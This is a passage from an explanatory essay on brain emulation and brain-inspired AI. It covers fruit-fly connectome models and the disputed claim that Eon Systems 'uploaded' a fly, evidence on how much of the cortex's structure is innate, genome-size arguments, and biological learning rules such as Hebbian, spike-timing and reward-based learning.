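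Some of the predictions were surprising. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would discourage feeding but couldn't prevent it when the fly tasted strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both predictions, although earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch sensors connect directly to the same neuron, through 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would strongly activate it, although someone going only by the synapse counts would probably have expected both to.

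### What the 91% figure measures

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 of the model's predictions, and 91% agreed with experiments. The predictions were narrow, such as whether a certain neuron responds to water or whether a fly feeds less when that neuron is silent. The 91% therefore does not measure how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces.

The model's overall accuracy also depends heavily on the screen of 106 cell types, most of which don't move the mouthpart. Predicting that none of them would move it would have been right for 92 types (87%), while the model was right for 101 (95%). On the remaining predictions, the model's accuracy was 84%. That is still impressive for a model with one tuned number. Raising or lowering that number by 30% reduced the overall accuracy only to between 85% and 88%.

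The model's mistakes have plausible explanations. Its neurons never fire spontaneously, so inhibiting a quiet neuron changes nothing. In a living fly, one neuron can activate another by silencing a third that inhibits it, and the model missed a cell type that probably works this way. It also failed on a cell type that seems to depend on neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model will do badly wherever either mechanism matters, and that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

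### Training the fly's visual system

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in the unknown properties of neurons. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, which contains 64 types of cell repeated across the visual field, tens of thousands of neurons in all. They took the connections between cells from the connectome but left other quantities free, such as how quickly each type of cell responds. Shiu and colleagues put the number of free parameters at 734. Lappalainen's team then trained the network to estimate how a scene moves across the eye, as engineers would train any artificial network.

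The team didn't train the model on recordings from flies' neurons, but its activity agreed with measurements from 26 studies. According to a post on the website Machine Learning for Science (2024), the team made progress by removing details. They had planned to use several visual tasks and complex synapses, but succeeded with a single task and simple synapses.

This is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot about what individual cells do from a circuit's wiring and purpose. But the method needs a circuit whose purpose they can state precisely, and most of the human cortex has no obvious task to train a model on. It also helps that the fly's visual system repeats the same few cell types hundreds of times.

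### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly beside an image of a flickering brain. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. On 8 March, Eon Systems (2026) announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly", and said it took seriously the possibility that the fly had experiences. Two days later, the company published a much more cautious technical post, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which explains that the team had mainly combined existing models.

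| Part of the demonstration | Origin |
|---|---|
| Brain | Shiu and colleagues' model, based on the connectome |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' model, which currently has little effect on behaviour |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Detailed movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Links between brain, body and surroundings | Settings that the team chose largely by hand |

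The brain model and the virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a handful of output neurons, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Of the neurons the program reads, two types control steering, another sets the forward speed, others trigger grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. The controllers turn these signals into joint movements, which change what the fly senses next.

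Eon Systems compares its output neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, from which an observer can predict the car's motion without modelling the engine. The connectome affects when the simulated fly turns, grooms or eats, but doesn't compute the movements of its six legs. The company also says that the demonstration largely omits learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and does not prove that wiring alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

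Many neuroscientists objected to the word "uploaded". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the controllers could make almost any signal look like fly behaviour, even the output of a random number generator. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, thinks an upload should carry the memories of one particular animal, and this model was generic.

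*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic movement can be misleading. The researchers connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. Signals from 148 sensors on the body went to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. The researchers then trained an artificial network to convert the worm's motor neuron activity into commands for the fly's legs. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs and a fly has more leg motor neurons than a worm has neurons in total. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network would have worked just as well as the worm's nervous system, because only the artificial network was trained.

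Eon's fly differs from the sphinx in that Eon's team did not train a new network to interpret the brain's output, and its brain model had already passed many tests of its own. But the sphinx shows that a video of a fly walking can't count as evidence that the brain behind it is accurate. A useful control, which Eon's post does not report, would be to shuffle the model's wiring, as Shiu and colleagues did, and see whether the virtual fly still finds its food.

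Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, replied that uploading can happen at different levels. The Verge reports that he still called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and cited "91% behavior accuracy", a figure its reporter could not interpret. The 91% figure probably comes from the 164 predictions Shiu and colleagues made before the model had a body. Philip Shiu is now a senior scientist at Eon and co-wrote the State of Brain Emulation Report.

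Andregg is right that emulations can be more or less complete. But if any model based partly on real wiring counts as a partial upload, the 2024 brain model already was one, as were many earlier models of smaller circuits. It is clearer to call the brain model a crude attempt at emulation, because its parts correspond to real neurons, and the walking a simulation, because the controllers only imitate how walking looks.

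A newer map could eventually let researchers replace those controllers. The 2024 map covers only the brain, but the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord, sends the detailed commands to the legs and wings. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It has more than 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections, according to *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026), which also describes how programmers quickly used the map to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber.

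These games don't show that the wiring works as it does in a fly. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Mineault examines the demonstrations whose code he could find and concludes that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber version said it had learned only one track and hardly used its visual input. Other programmers trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, the same shortcut that made the sphinx walk.

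### How to recognise a good emulation

One way to test a brain model is to have it predict neural activity that was not in its training data. ZAPBench, which Lueckmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this for a larval zebrafish, whose transparent brain contains about 100,000 neurons. The researchers recorded more than 70,000 of them about once per second for two hours, while the fish responded to moving patterns, flashes and other scenes. A model receives a stretch of this activity as input and has to predict the activity that follows. The scenes fall into nine groups, and the researchers kept one out of the training data to test whether models can also predict activity in unfamiliar conditions.

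Immer and colleagues trained a network to predict the recordings directly as three-dimensional video. In the unfamiliar condition, it generalised better when predicting one step ahead than further ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help. ZAPBench gives different groups a common score, which the field has mostly lacked. However, one recording per second is too slow to show individual spikes, and a pure simulation can also score well. The same fish's connectome is in preparation, which will let researchers test whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

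In 2022, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed another test, the embodied Turing test. A machine passes Turing's original test by conversing like a person, whereas an artificial animal passes the embodied version by moving through the world and dealing with it as skilfully as a living one. This is a sensible goal for AI, which doesn't have to work like an animal inside. It is a poor test of emulation on its own, because the sphinx could pass a version limited to walking. A broader version would be harder to cheat, especially if it included situations that the builders had not prepared for.

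Interfering with the brain is a stricter test of a model, and Shiu and colleagues did so by silencing neurons in living flies. The experiments confirmed five of the six types of neuron that the model predicted were important for drinking water, but also showed that one of the five it predicted were unimportant did matter. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a similar success with a model of grooming, which identified ten types of neuron that probably coordinate the movements. When researchers activated one inhibitory type, flies stopped grooming almost immediately.

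So far, such tests cover only a few circuits and mostly check whether a response occurs, not exactly when or how strongly. The Carboncopies Foundation would also compare the model's internal activity with the animal's when the animal is doing nothing in particular. Shiu and colleagues' model would fail that test because its neurons do not fire unless stimulated.

### From flies to larger brains

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much a brain's structure can reveal about its function, and The Transmitter reports that they still do. Work on the fly has strengthened the case that structure can reveal a lot. A model with identical neurons, guessed chemical signals and one tuned number predicted the effect of silencing particular cells, which few people would have expected. Comparing the fly with the worm also suggests that a larger brain isn't always harder to model. Fly neurons mostly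 seem to suit a simple spiking model, whereas the worm relies on smoothly varying voltages and signals outside its synapses. Mammalian neurons resemble the fly's in this respect.

But the best results come from short pathways between a sense and a movement, which researchers chose partly because they already understood them well. Brains also differ little from one fly to another. Mineault points out that wiring largely determines function in a fly, while learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. A modeller can therefore combine data from many flies, which would not work for copying one person's knowledge. Even so, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although nobody has a complete mouse connectome.

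The fly models also don't learn the way flies do. The connections in Shiu and colleagues' model never change. Lappalainen and colleagues' network was trained, but the training made up for missing measurements and did not represent anything a fly learns during its life. A real male fly that a female has rejected remembers the experience and changes how he courts. No current model reproduces this from the wiring of a whole brain, and until one does, fly models can't show whether a copied brain could learn.

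## How much of the cortex's structure is innate

Learning shapes a mammal's cortex much more than a fly's brain, so anyone who wants to build something like a cortex without copying one needs to know how much structure it has before learning begins. If it starts as one general learning device repeated across the whole sheet, understanding one patch gives them most of what they need, and training can supply the rest. If each ability depends on its own inherited circuit, they have to find separate circuits for recognising faces, grammar, planning and perhaps hundreds of other abilities. The question matters less for whole brain emulation, because a scan of an adult brain captures inherited and learned wiring together.

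In 1998, Bostrom thought the cortex was probably a general learning device. His evidence came mostly from experiments on animals and studies of people with blindness or brain damage, and some of those studies show less than his summary suggests.

### One circuit, repeated

The human cortex is two to four millimetres thick, and in most places its cells form six layers. In the standard description, sensory signals pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and enter the cortex mainly at layer 4. Cells there excite layers 2 and 3, which send signals to other cortical areas and down to layer 5. Layer 5 sends signals to deeper parts of the brain and the spinal cord, and layer 6 sends signals back to the thalamus. The main areas for vision, hearing and touch share this layout.

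In the 1950s, the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes straight down through the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Nearly all the cells along each path responded to the same kind of stimulus on the same part of the body. His 1978 essay *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* proposed that every region of the cortex performs the same basic operation, and that regions do different jobs because they have different inputs and outputs. On this view, the visual cortex is visual because signals from the eyes happen to arrive there. Bostrom cites a 1989 book by the anatomist E. L. White for the similar claim that the likeness between cortical areas and between species extends "even to the specific details of cortical circuitry".

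That claim was too strong even then. The primary visual cortex of primates has about twice the neuron density of other areas, and the motor cortex has only a thin layer 4. Since then, biologists have learned to sort cells by which genes are active in them. Tasic and colleagues (2018), in *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, sorted 23,822 cells from two distant areas of the mouse cortex into 133 types. Nearly all the inhibitory types appeared in both areas, but most of the excitatory types appeared in only one. Jorstad and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*, compared eight areas of the human cortex and found the same 24 broad groups of cells in all of them, though in considerably different proportions. The primary visual cortex also had some specialised cells that the other areas lacked.

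These atlases show that the cortex varies from area to area, but the areas could still compute the same things. Excitatory cells carry an area's output over long distances, so areas with different targets may need different excitatory cells even if they process their inputs in the same way. The atlases are still compatible with a weaker form of Mountcastle's hypothesis, in which areas share a common plan with local adjustments. Anyone building AI by imitating the cortex would have to find out which adjustments matter, and a catalogue of active genes doesn't identify them.

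### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

A more direct test is to send one sense's signals to another sense's part of the cortex. Mriganka Sur and colleagues did this in 1988 with newborn ferrets, whose fibres from the thalamus have not yet grown into the cortex. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*, a review, traces the method to earlier work on hamsters. Surgeons destroy part of the midbrain where many fibres from the retina normally end, and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus. Fibres from the retina then grow into the auditory thalamus, which sends their signals along its usual route to the auditory cortex.

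Cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light, and some responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do. The auditory cortex normally contains a one-dimensional map of sound frequency, from low to high, but in rewired animals Roe, Pallas and colleagues found a two-dimensional map of the visual field (*A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex*, 1990).

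Sharma, Angelucci and Sur made the most detailed comparison in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). In a normal visual cortex, neighbouring cells respond most strongly to edges at similar angles, and the preferred angle rotates around points called pinwheel centres. Long sideways connections link patches of cells with similar preferred angles. The researchers imaged cortical activity while ferrets looked at striped patterns, and recorded from individual cells. They also injected a tracer that travelled back along the fibres, revealing which cells connected to the injection site.

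| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference of cells for one angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response in the images |
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Main direction of the connections | Across the brain | Across the brain | Front to back |

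Individual cells had become as selective as those in the visual cortex, but the map's regions were larger and less regular. The sideways connections had changed most of the way from the auditory pattern to the visual one.

Sur's laboratory also tested whether the animals could use these signals. The researchers rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animal to go to one spout when it saw a light and to another when it heard a sound. They then showed lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway could see. The ferrets behaved as if they had seen a light rather than heard a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though not as well as with normal vision.

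### Did the auditory cortex take on a new job?

Bostrom concluded from results like this that areas of the cortex could learn one another's functions. The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disagree. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they re-examine many of the classic experiments, including the ferret work, and argue that no part of the cortex ever takes on a function unrelated to its original one, even early in life. They think apparent changes of function come from the strengthening of inputs and abilities that the region already had.

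Part of their argument is that maps of the cortex usually label each patch with the stimulus that excites it most and ignore its weaker responses. When a monkey loses a finger, the patch that responded most to it seems to switch to the neighbouring fingers, but it may have responded weakly to them all along. In that case, the injury only removed the strongest signal.

Some evidence from ferrets supports this reading. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports that some neurons in the auditory cortex of normal ferrets respond to light. Sharma and colleagues saw no response to light when they imaged the primary auditory cortex of two normal animals, but imaging pools the activity of many cells and could easily miss the few that respond. Still, it is hard to see how strengthening a few scattered responses could triple the number of connected patches and change the direction in which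 they run, so the pattern of signals from the eyes must have shaped the wiring.

Visual input did not shape everything in the rewired auditory cortex. Roe and colleagues attribute its map of visual space partly to activity from the retina and partly to the auditory pathway's own connections from thalamus to cortex, which the surgery left in place. Makin and Krakauer can also cite the disorderly maps and the animals' poorer eyesight as signs of an inherited blueprint. But Sharma and colleagues note that most of the retinal fibres reaching the rewired cortex come from a different class of cell than those supplying the visual cortex. The auditory cortex may therefore have done worse partly because it received worse signals, and the experiment can't separate this explanation from an inherited blueprint.

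Another ferret experiment complicates both sides' arguments. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, damaged the hearing of three young ferrets with drugs and recorded from 132 neurons once the animals had grown up. In the core auditory cortex, 72% of the neurons responded to touch, compared with 1% in ferrets that could hear. Many researchers had expected little change in a primary area. Yet a tracer showed that the area received its fibres from essentially the same places as in normal animals, so the touch signals probably joined the auditory pathway in the brainstem.

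This dispute matters less than it seems to for people trying to build AI by imitating the brain. Makin and Krakauer argue that the auditory cortex could process visual signals only because it already had the necessary computing ability. If they are right, one circuit design serves both senses, as Mountcastle's hypothesis predicts. The result would have been worse for imitation if the auditory cortex had received good visual signals but couldn't process them.

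The ferret experiments don't support a much broader claim, though, because vision and hearing are similar jobs for the cortex. Both involve finding local patterns in signals from an orderly sheet of receptors. Nobody has shown that the auditory cortex could learn to plan or use grammar. Sur was also careful about the medical implications. Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes him as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

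### Transplants and gene gradients

Bostrom also cites a 1991 experiment by Bradley Schlaggar and Dennis O'Leary as evidence that visual cortex can take over functions of the cortex that handles touch. They moved pieces of visual cortex from rat embryos into the touch area of newborn rats. In that area, a normal rat has a grid of cell clusters called barrels, one for each large whisker. The transplants developed barrels too, once fibres from the touch part of the thalamus had grown into them. But this result was anatomical, and Schlaggar and O'Leary didn't show that the rats could use the transplants to feel their way around.

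The experiment was part of a debate about how the cortex divides into areas. Pasko Rakic proposed in 1988 that genes mark out a "protomap" before any signals arrive from the thalamus. O'Leary argued the following year that the early cortex is much the same throughout, and that incoming fibres give each area its character. Both were partly right. *Regulation of Area Identity in the Mammalian Neocortex by Emx2 and Pax6* examined two genes with opposing gradients of activity across the developing cortex. Emx2 is most active towards the back and Pax6 towards the front. In mice without a working Emx2 gene, the areas at the front expanded and those at the back shrank. Mice without working Pax6 showed the opposite. These mice die at birth, so experience can't explain the difference.

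*The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, a review, describes development as a series of steps. The cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of genes and signalling molecules then give each region a rough identity, boundaries form, and neural activity helps build the fine structures specific to each area, such as the whisker barrels. Flexibility also declines with age. Human visual-cortex neurons grown from stem cells connect well when transplanted into the damaged visual cortex of an adult mouse, but much less well in damaged motor cortex. The embryonic tissue that Schlaggar and O'Leary used was not yet as committed to one region as these neurons were.

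Bostrom's main theoretical support was *The neural basis of cognitive development* (Quartz and Sejnowski, 1997). It argues that the cortex builds its ways of representing the world as it grows, influenced by activity from the environment, and that this kind of learning greatly reduces what genes have to specify in advance. One of the many replies published alongside it, *Radical empiricism is not constructive* (1997), objected that such a theory would produce a brain that "could not act", and that some of the supporting computational arguments were wrong. The first objection is serious for an account of a whole animal, which has to suck, cry or run before its cortex has learned much. It is weaker against an account of the cortex alone, if other parts of the brain can keep the animal alive in the meantime.

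An ability can sit in roughly the same place in everyone's cortex without having an inborn circuit. Reading, for example, depends on nearly the same small patch of cortex in every literate person, yet evolution can't have made a circuit for it, because writing is only about five thousand years old and most people's ancestors could not read. Saygin and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in a child's brain at five predicted where the reading patch would appear. An AI built by imitating the brain may therefore need the brain's large-scale wiring, which determines the signals each patch receives, more than a separate design for each patch.

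### Blind readers and early injuries

Bostrom's best-known human evidence comes from people who lost their sight early in life. Cohen and colleagues (1997) asked blind volunteers to identify Braille or raised Roman letters by touch while a magnetic coil briefly disrupted parts of the brain. When the coil disrupted the visual cortex, the blind readers made mistakes and felt distorted shapes. The same disruption did not affect sighted people's sense of touch. The blind readers must therefore have been using their visual cortex for the task. Consistent with this, a woman who was blind from birth and read Braille fluently suddenly lost that ability after a stroke damaged her visual cortex on both sides. *TMS of the occipital cortex induces tactile sensations in the fingers* (2008) reports that stimulating the visual cortex made some blind Braille readers feel touches on their fingers, while sighted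 people saw only flashes of light.

But the visual cortex may not need years of blindness to begin processing touch. When sighted people wear a blindfold for several days, their visual cortex also begins to respond to touch, and these responses disappear soon after the blindfold comes off. This change is probably too fast to depend on new long-distance fibres growing. Sighted adults who took a nine-month Braille course also came to use parts of their visual cortex for reading by touch. These results fit Makin and Krakauer's explanation, because the pathways for touch seem to exist in everyone and to grow stronger with use. They also fit Mountcastle's, because reading by touch still involves recognising shapes, and a region that recognises shapes can perhaps do so using input from any sense.

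Early brain damage is a harder test, because it removes the original circuit. Bostrom says that when sizeable damage happens early enough, other areas can often take over. Language is the clearest example. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke* (2022), Elissa Newport and colleagues studied 15 young people who had a stroke in the left half of the brain around birth. Most people rely on the left half for language. These participants understood language normally using the right half, in areas that mirrored the usual ones. A fully general cortex could have put language almost anywhere. More likely, both halves start with areas suited to language, and the left one usually ends up handling it.

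Bostrom wondered whether there are small regions of cortex whose loss at birth would prevent someone from ever acquiring some high-level ability. Two studies suggest there may be. In *Early commitment of neural substrates for face recognition* (2000), Martha Farah and colleagues describe a boy whose brain was injured by meningitis when he was one day old. At 16 he still could not recognise faces, although the rest of his cortex had had his whole life to learn. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) reported on two adults who had injured the front of their cortex before they were 16 months old. Both grew up with severe difficulties in social and moral reasoning. These three cases give some reason to doubt that every healthy piece of cortex can learn any job, but they can't settle the matter, since the injuries may have been more extensive than the scans showed.

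Bostrom allowed one definite exception to his rule, the hippocampus, an older structure that stores new memories. He wrote that people who lose it can't learn new facts of any kind, which is too strong for damage in childhood. In the year he wrote his paper, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage to the hippocampus who could barely remember what had happened to them that day, but had learned to read and gained roughly normal general knowledge at ordinary schools. But nothing had replaced their memory for events, so an AI built by imitating the brain would probably need something that does the job of a hippocampus.

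### What fits in the genome

A different argument for a general-purpose cortex starts from the size of the genome. Zador, who helped to propose the embodied Turing test, sets out the arithmetic in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). Human DNA has about 3 × 10^9 letters. There are four possible letters, so each carries at most 2 bits:

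(3 × 10^9) × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits, or about 750 megabytes.

To specify a synapse, you have to say which of about 10^11 neurons it connects to, which takes log2(10^11), or about 37 bits. For 10^14 synapses, the total is

10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

which is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The result hardly depends on the details. If each neuron could choose only among its 10,000 nearest neighbours, a synapse would take about 13 bits, and the genome would still be too small by a factor of about 200,000.

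Genes therefore can't specify the brain's connections one by one, and most of a person's synapses must owe their exact positions to learning, chance, or rules that apply to many synapses at once. Zador argues that the cortex still needn't start out nearly blank, because a short rule can produce a great deal of structure. In the fly's motion-detecting system, for example, a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries could record how strongly each of the 64 cell types connects to every other, and the same table can apply across the whole visual field.

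Some inherited behaviour seems to need very little genetic information. One of Zador's examples is burrowing in wild mice. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and a second tunnel for escape, while closely related deer mice dig one short tunnel. Both do so even when raised in a laboratory without ever seeing a burrow. Hoekstra's laboratory at Harvard crossed the two species and traced the difference in tunnel length to about three regions of the genome and the escape tunnel to one.

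Zador and colleagues later tested the idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) by training a small "genome" network to generate the connections of a much larger one. On some tasks, they compressed the connections by several orders of magnitude, and the large network, with no training of its own, performed almost as well as a fully trained one. Short descriptions can therefore encode working skills, at least for tasks as simple as recognising digits.

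Genome capacity alone doesn't determine how much of an animal's wiring is innate. The worm's roughly 5,600 connections take about 8 bits each to specify, or around 46,000 bits in all, and its genome can hold about 4,000 times as much. Yet the wiring still varies considerably between individuals.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in 2010 that the size of the genome limits how much someone imitating the brain has to discover. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and that half of this concerns the brain and is equivalent to about a million lines of code. The biologist PZ Myers replied that DNA specifies proteins and is not a program for a brain, which forms only when those proteins fold, interact and guide the growth of cells in an embryo. A short file can produce a long film only with software to unpack it, and the genome likewise needs an embryo to produce a brain.

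Myers's objection rules out reading a brain's design from its DNA, but Kurzweil is still partly right. Anything evolution built into the human brain had to be inherited through the genome, so the inherited design can't contain trillions of unrelated details, though it could contain thousands of useful ones. A million lines of code may be short compared with a list of synapses, but a program that long would be very hard to guess.

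### The whale objection

Bostrom himself considers the objection that a large general-purpose cortex can't be enough for human language or abstract understanding, since whales and dolphins have larger cortices than people and don't seem to have either. The objection has grown stronger since 1998, because Mortensen and colleagues (2014) counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, roughly twice the human number.

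His evidence that dolphins lack language is not very convincing. In the experiment he describes, one dolphin learned to work a device that released fish into both halves of a divided pool. The researchers then moved that dolphin to the other half and put a second one beside the device. The second dolphin took just as long to work it out, so the first had apparently told it nothing. That could mean dolphins have no language, or only that they don't explain devices to each other. But few biologists would claim dolphins have anything like human language, and the objection doesn't depend on this experiment.

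Bostrom replies that a very simple difference could explain the gap. For example, people, but not whales, may have an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. He thinks it more likely that the human cortex has some unique structural features, but that these come from changes to a few basic parameters. The human line split from that of other apes too recently for evolution to have added much specific content to the cortex.

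Genetics partly supports him on the last point. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, most of which probably have little or no effect. That leaves room for more than a few parameters, but not for a new circuit for every human ability. However, this argument limits only what humans have that chimpanzees lack. An imitator who starts from nothing also has to supply everything the two species share, which evolution had hundreds of millions of years to develop. Whales may also be a poor comparison, because their cortex has no clear layer 4 and is organised differently from a primate's. If that difference matters, the circuit's design matters too, and White's claim that cortical circuits are alike across species was wrong in an important respect.

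### Drives from older parts of the brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, later gave a more detailed account of inborn drives than Bostrom's in his online series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and, he argues, learns from scratch. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains inherited circuits that determine what is good or bad for the animal.

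Byrnes uses "from scratch" to mean that the cortex's output is useless to the animal at first and becomes useful only through learning. His view allows for inborn layers, learning rules and long-distance connections, and for inborn differences between areas, so it is compatible with the gene gradients and most of the cell atlases. It would be wrong if some area of cortex could do a specific job well without having learned anything. The case of the boy who never learned to recognise faces is weak evidence against it, though he may have lost connections that the learning required.

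Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, has defended a similar division. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016), he, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording proposed that evolution supplied the brain with many internal goals to learn from, which vary between regions and change as the animal grows up. In a December 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Marblestone took up Byrnes's scheme and cited cell atlases as support. Yao and colleagues' 2023 atlas of the whole mouse brain has more than 5,000 clusters of cells, with far more varieties in the lower parts of the brain than in the cortex. You would expect this if evolution used relatively few genes for one widely repeated learning circuit and many more for a large collection of special-purpose circuits.

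Experiments on the hypothalamus show how specific those circuits can be. Aponte and colleagues (2011) used light to activate one type of neuron there in well-fed mice, which began to eat greedily within minutes, without training. When Lin and colleagues (2011) activated a different group, male mice attacked females and even an inflated glove. Animals also don't need their cortex for much of their inherited behaviour. Rats that lost their cortex soon after birth still eat, groom and play-fight with other young rats. Older regions can therefore run a newborn's behaviour while its cortex learns, which also answers the complaint that a brain like the one Quartz and Sejnowski describe could not act.

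The two parts have to work together, and the behaviour of newborn babies suggests how. Within an hour of birth, babies turn their heads to follow a pattern with three dark blobs where the eyes and mouth would be. A circuit in the midbrain could be enough for this, because it only has to keep faces in view until the cortex has seen enough of them to tell one from another. Similarly, an inborn liking for company or novelty could lead a child to collect years of the right kind of experience without specifying what the child will learn.

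If Byrnes is right, engineers who understand how the cortex works could build a powerful learner, but it would have no goals. It may not need human hunger or aggression, but it would need a substitute for curiosity and for whatever makes children want to talk to people. Byrnes thinks engineers could build a capable system with drives quite different from ours, and worries that they will, because it would have no innate reason to care about anyone. A system meant to develop as a person does would need drives much closer to ours, and neuroscientists are far from a complete list of human drives, let alone the circuits behind them.

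Estimates of the brain's computing power don't reflect this difficulty. The hypothalamus weighs about four grams, and even a very detailed model of it would add little to the computing power needed to run a whole brain. But it consists of many small clusters of cells that do different jobs, so understanding one doesn't help much in understanding the others. The inherited complexity that Bostrom feared finding in the cortex may be in the hypothalamus instead.

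## Learning rules in brains and in machines

If the cortex learns from scratch, as Byrnes argues, anyone who wants to build something like it must know how it changes its synapses. In 1998, Bostrom guessed that the brain has only two or three learning rules. He also thought Hebbian learning might scale better than backpropagation, which he believed worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons.

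He was wrong about backpropagation, which now trains networks with hundreds of billions of connections. Hebbian learning has so far scaled worse. It is still an open question whether the brain uses only a few learning rules, partly because the answer depends on what counts as one rule.

### Hebb's rule and spike timing

In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. The simplest formula for this is

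Δw = η × x × y,

where Δw is the change in the synaptic weight, x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the size of each step. If η is 0.1, x is 1 and y is 0.5, the weight rises by 0.05. Everything in the formula is available at the synapse itself, which makes the rule biologically plausible.

Taken literally, though, the rule makes weights grow without limit. Suppose a cell has a single input with an activity of 1, so that its own activity equals the weight. Each repetition then raises the weight by 10%, and a hundred repetitions multiply it by nearly 14,000. Modellers add a term that limits the weights, and real neurons that have been too active for too long weaken their synapses. Hebb's rule also has no goal, so it picks out things that tend to occur together whether or not they are useful to the animal.

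A later version takes account of the order of the spikes. In 1998, Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo made pairs of cultured rat neurons fire at controlled intervals. The synapse grew stronger if the sending cell fired just before the receiving cell and weaker if it fired just after. Modellers usually describe this as

Δw = +A × e^(−t/τ) if the sending cell fires first,

Δw = −A × e^(−t/τ) if it fires second,

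where t is the gap between the spikes. With typical values of 1% for A and 20 milliseconds for τ, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the weight by about 0.6%. A gap of 100 milliseconds changes it by less than 0.01%. This rule can learn that one event comes shortly before another, but not that a choice led to a reward several seconds later.

### Learning from reward

To learn from delayed rewards, a synapse needs some record of what it did. Theorists call this record an eligibility trace. It forms when the sending and receiving cells are active together and fades over the next few seconds. If a reward signal arrives before it has faded, the weight changes:

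δ = reward received − reward expected

Δw = η × δ × trace

If an animal expects a reward of 0.8 and receives 1, δ is 0.2. With a trace of 0.5 and an η of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.01. If no reward comes, δ is −0.8 and the weight falls by 0.04. Fuller versions of the rule also include changes in the future reward the animal expects.

There is good evidence that brains do something like this. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons behave much like δ. They fire more when a monkey gets an unexpected reward, don't react to an expected one, and fall silent when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In 2014, Yagishita and colleagues found that dopamine enlarged recently active synapses in slices of mouse brain, but only if it arrived within about two seconds of the activity.

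The rule's weakness is that every synapse receives the same δ. A cell that helped the animal find food gets the same signal as a cell that nearly spoiled the attempt, and their different effects show up only over many attempts. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much computation it takes to learn from a single score. Their method, which they don't propose as a model of the brain, makes many copies of a network with small random changes to the weights, scores each copy, and shifts the original towards the changes that scored well. They trained a language model from scratch this way, but only large populations worked. They used up to 1,048,576 copies per update, far more versions of itself than a brain could try out on each experience.

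### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is far more efficient because it works out a separate signal for every connection. Take a network with one input x, one hidden cell h and one output y, where

h = w1 × x and y = w2 × h.

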